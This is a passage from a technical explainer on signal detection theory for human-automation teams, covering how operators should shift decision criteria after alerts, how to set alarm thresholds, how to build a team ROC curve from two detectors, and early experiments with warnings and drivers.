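The last row is the weighted average of the rates after alerts and after silence. The person catches as many signals as before, so the aid's whole benefit in this example is a drop in the false-alarm rate from 0.58 to 0.45. Most of that drop occurs because the person requires stronger evidence when the aid is silent. The effective sensitivity is 1.30.

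That figure lies between the 1.25 of the verdict rules and the ceiling of 1.41 because only the aid rounds its evidence to a verdict. At the ceiling, the person would add the aid's exact evidence to their own. Under the contingent criterion model, the person still uses their own evidence in full but receives one of only two possible amounts from the aid, one for an alert and one for silence.

The two formulas for β* also confirm Murrell's result. U and p cancel when one criterion is divided by the other, leaving only the aid's hit and false-alarm rates. In the worked case, the two values of ln β* should therefore always be 1.63 apart. A person with d′ = 2 should keep the same distance in ln β*, which is half as far on the evidence scale (0.82). A person with a higher d′ needs a smaller shift of the criterion to give the aid its due weight.

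Prevalence also cancels, so low prevalence makes both criteria stricter but doesn't change the gap between them. In the earlier example, with threats in 1% of bags, an alert from the aid more than doubles the odds of a threat, just as it would if half the bags contained one. The criterion should therefore move by the same amount in both cases. An operator might reasonably feel that the alerts in the example mean nothing, because only about 2% of them are correct, but this low figure reflects the rarity of threats and doesn't alter how far the criterion should move.

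The rule has stayed in use. *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (2019) credits it to Robinson and Sorkin and builds on it to calculate how much responsibility a person bears when assisted by a classification system. *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems* (2023) relies on the same shift of criterion.

### Adjusting the criterion too little

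The findings of Ingleby and Murrell can be stated precisely with the contingent criterion model. Meyer and Kuchar divide the distance between the criteria a person uses by the optimal distance, both measured in ln β. A ratio of 1 means the person gives the aid the optimal weight, and a ratio below 1 means the person under-adjusts. At 0 the person ignores the aid, and at very high values the person simply obeys it.

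Even without an aid, people tend to move their criterion by less than the optimal amount when signals become more or less common or the payoffs change. Researchers call this "sluggish beta", and Meyer and Kuchar list examples from industrial inspection, the reading of dental X-rays and military target detection. An alarm changes the probability of a signal, and people respond weakly to such changes whatever their source, so too small a response to an alarm may have little to do with distrust of machines.

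The loss from adjusting too little depends on the aid's sensitivity. For the unbiased person and aid with d′ = 1, the full shift gives a d′eff of 1.30. Half the shift gives 1.23, so the person keeps about three quarters of the benefit. Even twice the optimal shift gives 1.17. If the aid has d′ = 3, however, half the optimal shift gives the team a d′eff of 2.74, which is worse than the aid alone, because the person overrules the much better detector too often.

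People make the opposite error with worthless aids. In experiments from 2001 that Meyer and Kuchar summarize, participants in a simulated production task decided whether to produce, using a continuous reading and a red or green warning light. In some conditions the light was unrelated to the state of the system, but participants still responded to it. The optimal shift there is zero, so any response is too large. People's responses vary with the quality of the aid, but less than they should, giving too much weight to the worst aids and too little to the best.

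Bartlett and McCarley raise a different objection, to the model itself. With optimal criteria, the model predicts a single value of d′eff for each pair of detectors. If researchers allow the criteria to fall short of optimal by any amount, they have to estimate them from the data they wanted to predict. The model can then describe a poor team after the fact, but it can't give a designer a figure in advance. The prediction that people will do worse than 1.30 is weak, since it fits 1.25 as well as 0.9.

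### Choosing the alarm's threshold

Sorkin and Woods's main practical conclusion was that the whole system does not perform best when the alarm's threshold is set to give the alarm itself the best balance of detections and false alarms, which is how designers usually set it. The system's performance is very sensitive to how the threshold interacts with the operator's monitoring strategy.

The detectors from the worked case illustrate this. Both again have d′ = 1, and signals and noise are equally common. The table gives the average weighted error total per 100 cases, counting each miss as 1 and each false alarm as 0.5, for three kinds of operator and three alarm thresholds. Operators who look at the data use the best criterion for what they know. An unaided person's total would be 20.2.

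| Operator's strategy | Alarm criterion −1.0 | Alarm criterion −0.69 | Alarm criterion −0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obeys the alarm without looking | 20.6 | 20.2 | 21.1 |
| Looks only after an alert | 18.4 | 18.7 | 20.3 |
| Looks at every case | 17.9 | 17.5 | 17.2 |

An alarm should have its criterion at −0.69 if it works alone or if its operator always obeys it. It should be more lenient if the operator looks only after alerts, because the operator can reject false alarms but never sees the cases the alarm misses. If the operator looks at everything, the alarm should be stricter than it would be alone, because the operator can also catch some of the alarm's misses.

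The table also shows that a wrong assumption about the operator can raise the cost more than a moderate error in the threshold. For a fully attentive operator, the best and worst of these three thresholds differ in cost by only 0.7. But if a designer chooses −0.3 on the assumption that the operator is fully attentive, and the operator is busy with other work and looks only after alerts, the cost rises from 17.2 to 20.3. This eliminates the entire advantage over working without an alarm.

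Sorkin and Woods also found that the whole system may be limited to a narrow range of detection and error rates. For instance, an alarm with a threshold of −0.3 catches 79% of signals, so an operator who checks only after an alert cannot catch more than that.

Workload, by contrast, is a reason to raise the threshold. In this example, an alarm set at −1.0 would sound in 81 of every 100 cases. If so many alerts hurried an operator who looks only after alerts, and cut that operator's d′ from 1 to 0.5, the cost would rise from 18.4 to 20.5, slightly above the cost for an unhurried operator with no alarm. Sorkin and Woods therefore recommend adjusting the automatic subsystem to suit the operator's workload.

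Wickens and Colcombe also report, from the same analysis, that a person with an alarm may outperform the person alone only if the alarm's false-alarm rate is fairly low. This cannot hold for an ideal operator with unlimited time, who could always ignore a useless alarm and do no worse than alone. It makes sense for operators with limited time for each alert, and it conflicts with the common practice of setting alarms very leniently so that they miss nothing.

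An alarm that conveys more than a yes or no can ease the conflict. Sorkin and Woods argued that an alarm with several levels would help operators decide where to direct their attention, as Clark and Bustamante (2008) recount in *Enhancing Decision Making by Implementing Likelihood Alarm Technology in Integrated Displays*. Such an alarm would also restore some of the information that a yes-or-no verdict discards. Clark and Bustamante tested the idea on 40 students, who had to decide which engine alarms to act on during a simplified flight simulation. Graded alarms made these decisions more accurate, especially when real malfunctions were rare. Wickens and Colcombe, who had student pilots watch for traffic conflicts while keeping a cursor on target, found no overall benefit of three levels over two. In the first of their two experiments, though, the three-level alert was less accurate than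 the two-level one, with a d′ of 1.15 against 1.33, which put it at a disadvantage.

Letting operators set the threshold themselves would draw on their knowledge of their own habits and workload, but according to *The Intricacies of User Adjustments of Alerting Thresholds* (2017), users often cannot identify the best setting, partly because the information they need is difficult to collect. An operator would have to know the prevalence of signals and the alarm's hit and false-alarm rates at each setting. Where signals are rare, it can take years of work to observe enough of them.

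## Building the team's ROC curve from two individual curves, 1991 to 1995

In the contingent criterion model, a person has two criteria once the aid's threshold is fixed. A designer who can still change that threshold needs the team's full ROC curve, which shows the best performance the pair can reach under any combination of settings. Around 1990, engineers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and Purdue University worked out how to build this curve from the two members' individual curves.

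### Two decision makers with one payoff

The mathematics came from research on organizations. In *Designing an Organization in a Hypothesis Testing Framework*, Papastavrou, Pothiawala and Athans (1989) looked for the best way to organize a team whose members each see part of the evidence and can exchange only short messages. Their test problem was detection, for instance of a military target. A "consulting" member observes first and sends a message to a "primary" member, who also makes an observation and then decides for the team. They wanted to calculate the best performance such a team could achieve, partly as a benchmark for studies of real people. They therefore assumed that the members were "perfect decision robots", with no emotions or conflicts, who only try to minimize the team's expected cost.

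Lehto and Papastavrou at Purdue applied this approach to warnings in *A Distributed Signal Detection Theory Model* (1991), treating the warning as the consulting member and the person as the primary one. Their model extends ordinary signal detection theory from one detector with one criterion to two detectors with three criteria. The aid has one criterion, and the person has two, one for after an alert and one for after silence. All three are set for the same payoff, which depends only on the team's final answer, so a false alarm from the aid carries no penalty if the person rejects it. Meyer and Kuchar credit Papastavrou and Lehto (1995) with the graphical method for constructing the team's curve.

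The model assumes that:

- the person and the aid have the same payoff, and an alert has no cost of its own;
- the person knows the prevalence, the costs of errors and the aid's hit and false-alarm rates, and makes the best use of them;
- conditional independence holds;
- cases are independent of one another over time;
- the aid sends one of two messages, and the team gives one of two answers;
- an alert changes the person's criterion but not the person's ROC curve.

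Meyer and Kuchar also assume normal distributions with equal spread, but the construction works with any two concave curves, including ones measured in an experiment. Conditional independence is harder to give up. Without it, the likelihood ratios of the two members no longer multiply, and a simple criterion on the person's evidence may not be the best way to decide. The survey *Decentralized Detection* describes the general problem without conditional independence as intractable. The assumption that alerts don't change the person's curve is easier to relax. An analyst can measure one curve after alerts and another after silence, then take one point from each.

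### The construction in five steps

1. Fix the aid's threshold. This gives one point on the aid's curve, with false-alarm rate F_A and hit rate H_A.

2. Choose two points on the person's curve, (F₁, H₁) for use after an alert and (F₀, H₀) for use after silence.

3. Calculate the team's rates:

   F = F_A × F₁ + (1 − F_A) × F₀

   H = H_A × H₁ + (1 − H_A) × H₀

4. To find the best two points for step 2, choose a target slope λ for the team's curve. After an alert, the person should work where their own curve has the slope λF_A/H_A. After silence, they should work where it has the slope λ(1 − F_A)/(1 − H_A).

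5. Repeat this for every λ and every threshold of the aid, plot the resulting points, and keep the outer boundary.

The equations in step 3 are the weighted averages used earlier for the pooled rates. Prevalence and costs determine the target slope λ, which is the β* for the team as a whole. The two slopes in step 4 are the contingent criteria that Bayes' theorem gives.

Step 4 can also be derived without Bayes' theorem, by asking what the team gains from a small change. Suppose the person becomes slightly more lenient after alerts, so that F₁ rises by a tiny amount. H₁ rises by that amount times the slope of the person's curve. But alerts occur in only a share F_A of noise cases and a share H_A of signal cases. The team therefore gains hits and false alarms in the ratio

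(slope of the person's curve) × H_A / F_A

After an alert, the person should become more lenient until this ratio falls to λ, where the slope of the person's ROC curve is λF_A/H_A. The same reasoning gives the slope after silence. If the two ratios differed, say 2 after alerts and 1 after silence, being a little more lenient after alerts and a little stricter after silence would let the team catch more signals with the same number of false alarms.

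### What the construction looks like on the graph

Two boxes drawn on the ROC graph meet at the aid's point. The lower box runs from the graph's lower left corner to that point, so it is F_A wide and H_A tall. The upper box runs from that point to the upper right corner, so it is 1 − F_A wide and 1 − H_A tall. Each box holds a copy of the person's whole curve, shrunk to fit.

The small curve in the lower box shows the results of the "both" rule, in which the person never answers "signal" when the aid is silent and judges the evidence only after an alert. The small curve in the upper box shows the "either" rule, in which the person accepts every alert and judges the evidence only when the aid is silent. The two curves meet at the aid's own point, where the person always follows the aid.

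Any other strategy combines a step from each box. The first step runs from the graph's lower left corner to a point on the lower small curve, and the second runs from the aid's point to a point on the upper small curve. Adding the two steps gives the team's point. A person who ignores the aid uses the same point of their own curve in both boxes, so the steps add up to that point wherever the aid's threshold lies.

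Shrinking a curve into the lower box multiplies its slope at every point by H_A/F_A, and shrinking one into the upper box multiplies it by (1 − H_A)/(1 − F_A). On the graph, the rule in step 4 therefore means that the best team point with slope λ combines the points where the two shrunken curves each have slope λ.

With normal distributions of equal spread, a person's curve is almost vertical at the start and almost flat at the end. Some point on it always has the required slope, so an ideal person never ignores the aid completely and can always overrule it given strong enough evidence. This is not true of all curves. In *On Optimal Distributed Decision Architectures In A Hypothesis Testing Environment* (1992), Papastavrou and Athans analyzed detectors whose curves have the form H = F^α, with α between 0 and 1. The slope of such a curve never falls below α. They proved that when the more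 sensitive of two such detectors reports first, the other should accept every alert regardless of its own evidence, so the "either" rule is then the best strategy.

### Two points worked in full

The table applies the construction to two aids with d′ = 1, the unbiased one from the earlier example of shifting criteria and one with a very lenient criterion of −1. It uses λ = 1, which is the right slope when signals and noise are equally common and the two errors are equally bad. The person also has d′ = 1. The person's criterion is the natural logarithm of the required slope, divided by the person's d′.

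| | Unbiased aid: alert | Unbiased aid: silence | Lenient aid: alert | Lenient aid: silence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of noise cases | 0.309 | 0.691 | 0.691 | 0.309 |
| Share of signal cases | 0.691 | 0.309 | 0.933 | 0.067 |
| Required slope | 0.446 | 2.241 | 0.741 | 4.618 |
| Person's criterion | −0.807 | 0.807 | −0.300 | 1.530 |
| Person's F | 0.621 | 0.096 | 0.421 | 0.021 |
| Person's H | 0.904 | 0.379 | 0.788 | 0.152 |

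With the unbiased aid, the team's rates are

F = 0.309 × 0.621 + 0.691 × 0.096 = 0.258

H = 0.691 × 0.904 + 0.309 × 0.379 = 0.742

and d′eff is about 1.30. With the lenient aid, the same calculation gives a false-alarm rate of 0.30, a hit rate of 0.75 and a d′eff of about 1.19.

The lenient aid helps less because its two messages are so unequal as evidence. It sounds for 69% of harmless bags, so an alert is weak evidence of a threat and moves the person's criterion only to −0.30. Silence is strong evidence that a bag is harmless, but if half the bags hold a threat, the aid stays silent for only 19% of all bags. The person uses this aid as well as possible, but the team's point still lies inside the boundary. With a better threshold for the aid, the team could reach a hit rate of about 0.78 at the same false-alarm rate of 0.30.

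### Setting all three criteria together

Trying every threshold, as in step 5, is reliable but slow. Papastavrou and Athans give a condition that the aid's best threshold must meet. Changing the aid's message from silence to an alert raises the person's chance of answering "signal" by F₁ − F₀ in noise cases and by H₁ − H₀ in signal cases. These differences measure how much the message matters in the two kinds of case. The aid's criterion, stated as a likelihood ratio, should therefore be

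λ × (F₁ − F₀) / (H₁ − H₀)

The aid's best criterion and the person's two best criteria depend on each other. One way to solve these coupled equations is to start with any values and update each side in turn. If a false alarm counts half as much as a miss and signals are as common as noise, then λ = ½, and an aid working alone should use a criterion of −0.69. Once the person adjusts to that setting, the aid's best criterion becomes −0.49. It moves to −0.39 after another round and settles at −0.28. The aid's criterion of −0.3 in the earlier worked case was therefore nearly optimal for working with the person.

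The table gives the solution for five values of λ, again with both members at d′ = 1. Its last two columns give points on the team's ROC curve.

| λ | Best criterion for the aid alone | Best criterion for the aid in the team | Person after an alert | Person after silence | F | H |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.39 | 0.56 | 0.19 | 1.88 | 0.04 | 0.34 |
| 2 | 0.69 | 0.28 | −0.30 | 1.33 | 0.12 | 0.55 |
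| 1 | 0 | 0 | −0.81 | 0.81 | 0.26 | 0.74 |
| ½ | −0.69 | −0.28 | −1.33 | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.88 |
| ¼ | −1.39 | −0.56 | −1.88 | −0.19 | 0.66 | 0.96 |

At λ = ½, for example, the person's criterion is −1.33 after an alert and 0.30 after silence. The aid's criterion is closer to zero in the team than alone, except at λ = 1, where both are 0. The person's two criteria already account for how common signals are and how serious each kind of error is, so the aid's criterion can be set to make both its alerts and its silences informative. Sorkin and Woods had concluded from their model that a warning usually needs a different threshold in a team than alone, and Lehto, Papastavrou and colleagues state the same for the distributed model in *An experimental comparison of conservative versus optimal collision avoidance warning system thresholds*.

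The condition is necessary but not sufficient for a solution to be the best. When several settings satisfy the equations, the analyst has to calculate the team's rates for each and compare them.

### Why the team's curve can have a dent

For any one threshold of the aid, the team's curve is concave if the person's curve is. The construction adds pieces of the two small curves, steepest first, so the sum can only become flatter from left to right. But each threshold produces its own curve, and the team's boundary follows whichever is highest at a given false-alarm rate. The boundary can have a dent where two of these curves cross. Papastavrou and Athans (1995), in *The team ROC curve in a binary hypothesis testing environment*, showed that this can happen even when both individual curves are smooth and strictly concave.

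As a made-up example, suppose a screener can only judge each bag as suspicious or not, with a false-alarm rate of 0.20 and a hit rate of 0.80. The aid has a strict setting, with a false-alarm rate of 0.10 and a hit rate of 0.60, and a lenient one, with rates of 0.40 and 0.90. Plotting each member's points and joining them with straight lines from (0, 0) to (1, 1) gives a concave ROC curve for each.

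| Strategy | F | H |
|---|---|---|
| Screener alone | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| Lenient aid, "both" rule | 0.08 | 0.72 |
| Strict aid, "either" rule | 0.28 | 0.92 |

Each team strategy suits a different setting of the aid. A lenient aid raises many false alarms, which the "both" rule removes. A strict aid misses many threats, which the "either" rule gives the screener a chance to catch. The dent in the team's ROC curve lies between the lenient and strict settings. At a false-alarm rate of 0.20, no fixed setting of the aid lets the team exceed a hit rate of 0.80, so the aid adds nothing there.

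The team can fill the dent by switching between the two strategies at random. If it uses the lenient aid with the "both" rule for 40% of bags and the strict aid with the "either" rule for the other 60%, its false-alarm rate is 0.4 × 0.08 + 0.6 × 0.28 = 0.20. Its hit rate is 0.4 × 0.72 + 0.6 × 0.92 = 0.84. By changing the proportions, the team can reach any point on the straight line between the two strategies.

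However, the screener and the aid must switch together. If each switches at random independently, some bags get the lenient aid with the "either" rule, which stops 52% of harmless bags, and others get the strict aid with the "both" rule, which catches only 48% of threats. The overall false-alarm rate is then 0.24 and the overall hit rate just under 0.80, slightly worse than the screener alone. Papastavrou and Athans call uncoordinated switching independent randomization and coordinated switching dependent randomization, and only the latter guarantees a concave team curve.

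A team that wants to minimize its average cost never needs to randomize, because one end of the straight line is always at least as good as any point between the ends. Randomization helps when a team must limit its false alarms. For example, an airport may have enough staff to search only 20% of harmless bags and want to catch as many threats as possible within that limit. Statisticians call this goal the Neyman-Pearson criterion.

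Research on decision fusion, which merges the decisions of several sensors, has since addressed the problem for parallel arrangements. Dong and Kam (2018), in *Parallel decentralized detection with dependent randomization*, describe systems in which the sensors and the fusion center, where their decisions are merged, must change their rules in step. *Dependent Randomization in Parallel Binary Decision Fusion* (2021) specifies when this coordination is necessary and how the system should respond if the sensors and the fusion center temporarily lose synchronization. Sensors can coordinate by sharing a sequence of random numbers, but a screener would need a display showing which setting the aid is using and would have to change their own rule from bag to bag. This is a heavy demand for only a few extra hits.

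Dents do not always occur. For the two normal detectors with d′ = 1, the aid's best criterion moves gradually as λ changes, and the five points in the earlier table show no sign of a dent.

### Why a tandem arrangement is never worse than a parallel one

Papastavrou and Athans prove that a tandem team can always match a parallel one, whatever the prevalence, the costs or the sensitivity of its members. They start with any parallel arrangement that uses the best possible criteria and the best rule for merging the two verdicts, then put the same screener and aid in tandem without changing the aid's criterion. The screener looks at the bag, forms the same verdict as in the parallel arrangement, and applies the merging rule to that verdict and the aid's output. The tandem team therefore gives the same answer as the parallel team for every bag.

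A tandem arrangement can usually do better than a parallel one, because the screener doesn't have to reduce their own impression to a yes or no before combining it with the aid's response. Under the "both" rule, a bag passes whenever the aid gives no alarm, however suspicious it looks to the screener, whereas in tandem the screener still stops the bag if it looks suspicious enough. With two detectors of d′ = 1 and equal numbers of threats and harmless bags, the best parallel arrangement is right 73% of the time and the best tandem arrangement 74%.

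The advantage is small enough that a person's mistakes can remove it. In this example, a screener who shifts their criterion by only half the optimal amount is right 73% of the time, no better than the parallel team. The theorem compares arrangements whose members all make the best use of what they know, so it doesn't show which arrangement works better with a given group of real screeners.

In an example with normal distributions, Papastavrou and colleagues measured how much performance a team loses when its consulting member can send only one of two messages. Most of the benefit of consulting came from a yes or no, which improved the result by 17% over a primary member working alone. A third possible message added another 4%, and passing on the full observation added 3% more. A richer message helped more when the better member made the final decision.

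In most human-machine teams the person decides last, even when the aid is more sensitive. Papastavrou and Athans found that the better member should not always decide last. In one of their examples with discrete evidence, where both states are equally likely and both errors equally bad, the team is wrong in 20% of cases if the better member reports first and in 21.25% if the better member decides last. When λ falls to 0.4, it is better for that member to decide last. For normal distributions with equal spread, they found numerically that the better member should always decide last, but they couldn't prove it.

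If two detectors have d′ values of 1 and 2, and the more sensitive one reports first with an unbiased criterion and λ = 1, the team's d′eff is 2.06. If the less sensitive one reports first, it is 2.16. The first member passes on its verdict but not the strength of its evidence, so the team loses less information when that member is the less sensitive one. By this reasoning, a highly sensitive aid should receive the screener's verdict and make the final decision. However, the model doesn't account for other considerations, such as who is responsible for a missed bomb.

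With three members, the tandem arrangement is no longer always better. Suppose a screener has two aids. In the direct design, both aids report to the screener. In the chain, the first aid reports to the second, which reports to the screener. If the screener can barely tell threats from harmless bags, the chain is better, because it still works as a tandem pair while the direct design is little more than two aids in parallel. But if all three members are identical and each has only a yes-or-no observation, the direct design is better, because it loses no information and the chain does. Gül (2025), in *Theoretical Bounds in Decentralized Hypothesis Testing*, reports the same pattern for chains and purely parallel networks. With two sensors the chain is at least as good, but with more sensors either can be better. As the number of sensors grows without limit, the error of the parallel network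 falls faster.

### Why selective warnings beat permanent ones

A warning printed on a product is present even when there is no danger. Lehto and Papastavrou compared such permanent warnings with selective ones, which appear only when something indicates a hazard, and concluded that selectivity always makes warnings more effective.

In this construction, a permanent warning is an aid that gives an alert in every case, so F_A and H_A are both 1. The required slope after an alert is then λ × 1/1 = λ, the same as without a warning. Since the aid is never silent, the team's curve is the person's own curve. The same is true of a warning that appears at random, because F_A and H_A are again equal.

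When a warning appears more often in signal cases than in noise cases, the two required slopes differ. A person with a smooth, strictly concave curve can then gain by using different points after an alert and after silence. An ideal person never loses by having the warning, because they can ignore it. But the gain may be tiny. Meyer and Kuchar calculate that a person with d′ = 1 reaches a d′eff of at most about 1.08 with an aid whose d′ is 0.5. If the person's curve has a sharp corner, as in the example with the dent, the gain can be zero at some false-alarm rates.

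The result concerns people who already know how common the hazard is and what it can do to them. The model doesn't include the benefit of telling people about a hazard for the first time, as a label on a can of solvent may do when it warns that the fumes are dangerous. Selectivity also requires an intermittent hazard, because a continuous one leaves no noise cases in which withholding the warning would be useful. Lehto and Papastavrou discuss the two kinds of hazard separately.

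## First tests of the team model with people, 1991 to 2000

The team ROC curve shows what an ideal person could achieve with an aid. In the 1990s, a few small experiments tested parts of Lehto and Papastavrou's model with real participants.

### Six people and a changing warning

Papastavrou and Lehto (1995) tested the model with six people. When they changed the level of the warning, the participants' behavior changed in ways consistent with the model. Meyer and Kuchar report that the teams also performed better than either the person or the warning system alone.

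This result rules out two simple explanations of how people use an aid. Someone who ignored it would perform as well as without it, and someone who always obeyed it would perform as well as the aid. But when the person and the aid are about equally sensitive, many ways of using the aid other than the one the model prescribes also beat both members. In the earlier example with two detectors of d′ = 1, half the optimal shift of criterion still gave a d′eff of 1.23, against 1.30 for the full shift. To tell a d′eff of 1.30 from 1.00 by two standard errors, an experimenter needs about 330 cases, but telling it from 1.23 takes about 6,000. It is therefore much easier to show that a team beats its members than to show that the person used the aid as the model prescribes.

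### Two ROC curves for one person

Papastavrou and Lehto's data also suggested that people may work on two different ROC curves, one when there is an alert and another when there is none. The model does not allow for this. One explanation, which Meyer and Kuchar repeat, is that people pay more attention after an alert and so collect and interpret their observations more carefully.

If that is right, the standard construction underestimates how well good teams perform. Suppose an alert raises the person's d′ from 1 to 1.3, while silence leaves it at 1. With an unbiased aid of d′ = 1 and the best criteria, the team's d′eff is then 1.42 instead of 1.30. This is slightly above the maximum of 1.41 for two detectors with d′ = 1, even though the aid still sends only a yes or no. The aid should also be a little more lenient, because each alert now makes the person look more closely as well as giving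 them information.

The explanation is plausible because looking closely is often more useful after an alert. Suppose one case in ten is a signal, the two errors are equally bad, and the person and the aid both have d′ = 1. Someone who answers "no signal" without looking is wrong in 20% of cases after an alert and 5% after silence. Looking and using the best criterion prevents about 1.4 errors per 100 cases after an alert, but fewer than 0.01 after silence. A person who finds looking tiring therefore has good reason to save the effort for alerts. By the same reasoning, there should be no such difference when half the cases are signals and the aid is unbiased, because the person is then equally uncertain after an alert and after silence.

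But two curves can also appear when the person gives every case equal attention, as in the made-up examples in the table.

| What differs | d′ after an alert | d′ after silence |
|---|---|---|
| Correlated evidence, lenient aid | 0.86 | 0.67 |
| Correlated evidence, strict aid | 0.67 | 0.86 |
| Mix of easy and hard signals | 1.60 | 0.99 |
| Signal evidence more spread out than noise evidence | 1.77 | 2.16 |
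| Criterion fluctuates after silence only | 1.00 | 0.78 |

In the first two rows, the person and the aid both have d′ = 1 over all cases, and their evidence has a correlation of 0.5 within signal cases and within noise cases. The aid's criterion is −1 (lenient) or +1 (strict). Cases that set off an alert also tend to look more suspicious to the person. This shift is larger among noise cases, because only unusually suspicious ones set off the aid, so the two distributions of the person's evidence move closer together. Silence shifts the person's evidence the other way, and more so among signal cases, which also brings the distributions closer. With a lenient aid, silence is more selective than an alert and reduces the person's d′ more, as the attention explanation predicts. The pattern reverses with a strict aid, because alerts are then more selective than silence.

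The third row assumes that half the signals are easy and half are hard, for both the person and the aid. The aid catches 90% of the easy signals and 40% of the hard ones. The person catches 90% and 50%, with a false-alarm rate of 0.20 throughout. Easy signals therefore make up 69% of the signals that trigger an alert but only 14% of those the aid misses. The person's hit rate is 0.78 after an alert and 0.56 without one, although they treat both groups the same way.

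The fourth row is the earlier example of a curve with s = 0.6. This unequal spread could hide a real gain in attention after alerts. If the noise evidence is more spread out than the signal evidence, the error could instead create an apparent gain.

In the last row, the person's criterion varies from case to case with a standard deviation of 0.8 when the aid is silent, perhaps because they trust its silence more on some cases than on others. This lowers the measured d′ without changing what the person sees, as it did for the screener who switched between two criteria at random.

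With only six people, the result could also be due to chance. Suppose each person judges 100 signal cases and 100 noise cases with an unbiased aid of d′ = 1, and the alerts do not affect sensitivity. The difference between a person's two d′ values would have a standard error of about 0.44, and the mean difference across the six people would have a standard error of about 0.18. About one such experiment in 20 would show a mean difference of 0.35 or more in either direction.

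An experimenter can remove the problems in the first three rows of the table by simulating the aid. A computer draws each output at random, with one fixed probability of an alert for all signal cases and another for all noise cases, so the outputs are unrelated to how difficult a case is or how suspicious it looks. With a real aid, the earlier check on the person's unaided answers serves the same purpose, and confidence ratings deal with unequal spread.

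A fluctuating criterion is harder to distinguish from careless observation, because both make a person's answers less consistent. Answers that depend on recent events are one clue to a fluctuating criterion. For example, if a person becomes stricter for a few cases after each false alert, the criterion is moving.

Even a real difference in sensitivity would not show whether people collect more information after an alert or make better use of the information they have. Varying the timing of the alert could help to distinguish these explanations. If an image appears for one second and the alert comes only after it has gone, the alert cannot affect where the person looks. An advantage that appears only when the alert comes before the image would suggest that the alert improves how people collect information. Recording eye movements is a more direct test of this.

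### When person and alarm share their evidence

Correlated evidence also lowers the performance of the team as a whole. Let r be the correlation between the two members' evidence within signal cases and within noise cases. The ceiling for two detectors that pool their full evidence is then

d′(max) = √[(d′₁² + d′₂² − 2r × d′₁ × d′₂) / (1 − r²)]

At r = 0, this is the earlier formula of Pollack and Madans. For two detectors with d′ = 1, the ceiling falls from 1.41 at r = 0 to 1.15 at r = 0.5, and approaches 1.00 as r approaches 1. If one detector is better than the other, the team can lose all its advantage over the better one at a correlation well below 1. With d′ values of 1 and 2 and a correlation of 0.5, the ceiling is exactly 2, so the weaker detector adds nothing.

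Elvers and Elrif tested the team model with people who monitored a system for abnormal states together with an automated alarm. In different conditions, the person and the alarm watched dependent, partially independent or independent sets of information. The experimenters also varied the criteria of both and gave the participants an easy or difficult simultaneous tracking task. The sensitivity of the whole system fell as the information became more dependent, which the theory predicts. The alarm's benefits did not always outweigh its drawbacks, especially in the more dependent conditions, which Elvers and Elrif consider closer to real life.

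A person who does not realize that their evidence overlaps with the aid's will also count the shared evidence twice. In the extreme case, the person and the aid see exactly the same evidence, both with d′ = 1, and the aid's criterion is −1. Suppose signals and noise are equally common, and misses and false alarms are equally bad. If the person uses the criteria that would be best under conditional independence, −0.30 after an alert and 1.53 after silence, they answer "signal" whenever the evidence exceeds −0.30, although the best criterion is 0. This error reduces correct answers by less than one percentage point here, so double counting alone may not explain why an alarm does harm. The team ROC curve also leaves out the harm from having to deal with the alarm during another task.

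### Learning how much an alarm is worth

The model assumes that people know the aid's error rates, but a new user has to learn them. Meyer and Ballas (1997), in *Two-detector signal detection analysis of learning to use alarms*, studied this learning over five blocks of 100 trials. Participants read a gauge-like display and decided whether a simulated system was intact or malfunctioning. One group had no warning. The other two had a warning as sensitive as the participant, with a criterion of either ln β = −1 or ln β = 5.

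If d′ were 2, for example, the lenient warning would detect 93% of malfunctions and sound in 31% of intact cases, while the strict one would detect only 7% of malfunctions and almost never give a false alert. Silence from the lenient warning would therefore be good evidence that the system was intact. The strict warning would stay silent during most malfunctions too, so when it was silent, the participant should judge the gauge nearly as if there were no warning system.

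Clear differences between the two warning conditions appeared within the first 100 trials, so people quickly noticed what kind of warning they had. After that, their criteria moved only slowly toward the optimum, and in some conditions not at all. Their responses were always less cautious than optimal. This agrees with the other evidence that people respond to an aid's properties but do not reach the best criteria, and it suggests that a few hundred more trials may not be enough for them to do so.

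Another result is harder to reconcile with the model. Participants in one of the warning conditions had the same optimal criterion as those without a warning, yet the two groups behaved differently from the first block on. The presence of a warning seems to have changed people's decisions even when its output did not justify a change. Predictions of aided performance based on a person's unaided criterion could therefore be wrong even when the aid's message is nearly useless.

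Learning is likely to be particularly slow with a strict warning. If half the trials were malfunctions, the strict warning in the example with d′ = 2 would sound only about three times in 100 trials, so a participant would have few chances to learn that its alerts are almost always right.

### Paid drivers and three warning thresholds

The driving-simulator experiment by Lehto and colleagues tested whether a warning needs a different threshold in a team. Drivers had to decide whether the gap in oncoming traffic was large enough to overtake, and earned money for safe passing decisions. Assigning monetary values to the outcomes lets experimenters calculate the best threshold. The study examined how well the drivers decided rather than how well they could see the gap.

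A collision avoidance system gave a warning when the probability that the gap was inadequate exceeded a threshold. At the control threshold, the system gave no warnings. It missed some inadequate gaps but gave no false alarms at the threshold that was optimal for the team, and it missed none but gave frequent false alarms at the threshold that was optimal for the system working alone.

Drivers performed best with the team threshold, and better with the other active threshold than with the control. But the other active threshold gave many false alarms, and four of the ten drivers using it occasionally ignored a warning and made risky attempts to pass. Lehto and colleagues suggest that earlier false alarms may have been the reason.

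A system that misses some hazards can be safer than one that misses none, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose a driver alone recognizes 80% of inadequate gaps and needlessly rejects 20% of adequate ones. Also assume that conditional independence holds and that the driver's criterion stays the same.

- With a system that catches 60% of inadequate gaps and gives no false alarms, the driver can safely obey every alert and has to judge only when the system is silent. The share of inadequate gaps that the driver tries to use falls from 20% to 8%, and needless waiting stays at 20%.
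- With a system that catches every inadequate gap but gives an alert for 40% of adequate ones, the driver can safely pass whenever it is silent and has to judge only after alerts. Needless waiting falls from 20% to 8%, but the driver still tries to use 20% of the inadequate gaps.

The second driver could avoid every inadequate gap by obeying all alerts, but would also turn down 40% of the adequate ones. A driver who is paid for passing safely has a reason not to turn those down, so the best strategy with such a system includes overruling some alerts. Ignoring a warning therefore does not by itself show distrust. Distrust would be the better explanation if drivers overruled more alerts just after a false one, because in the model each case is independent of the last.

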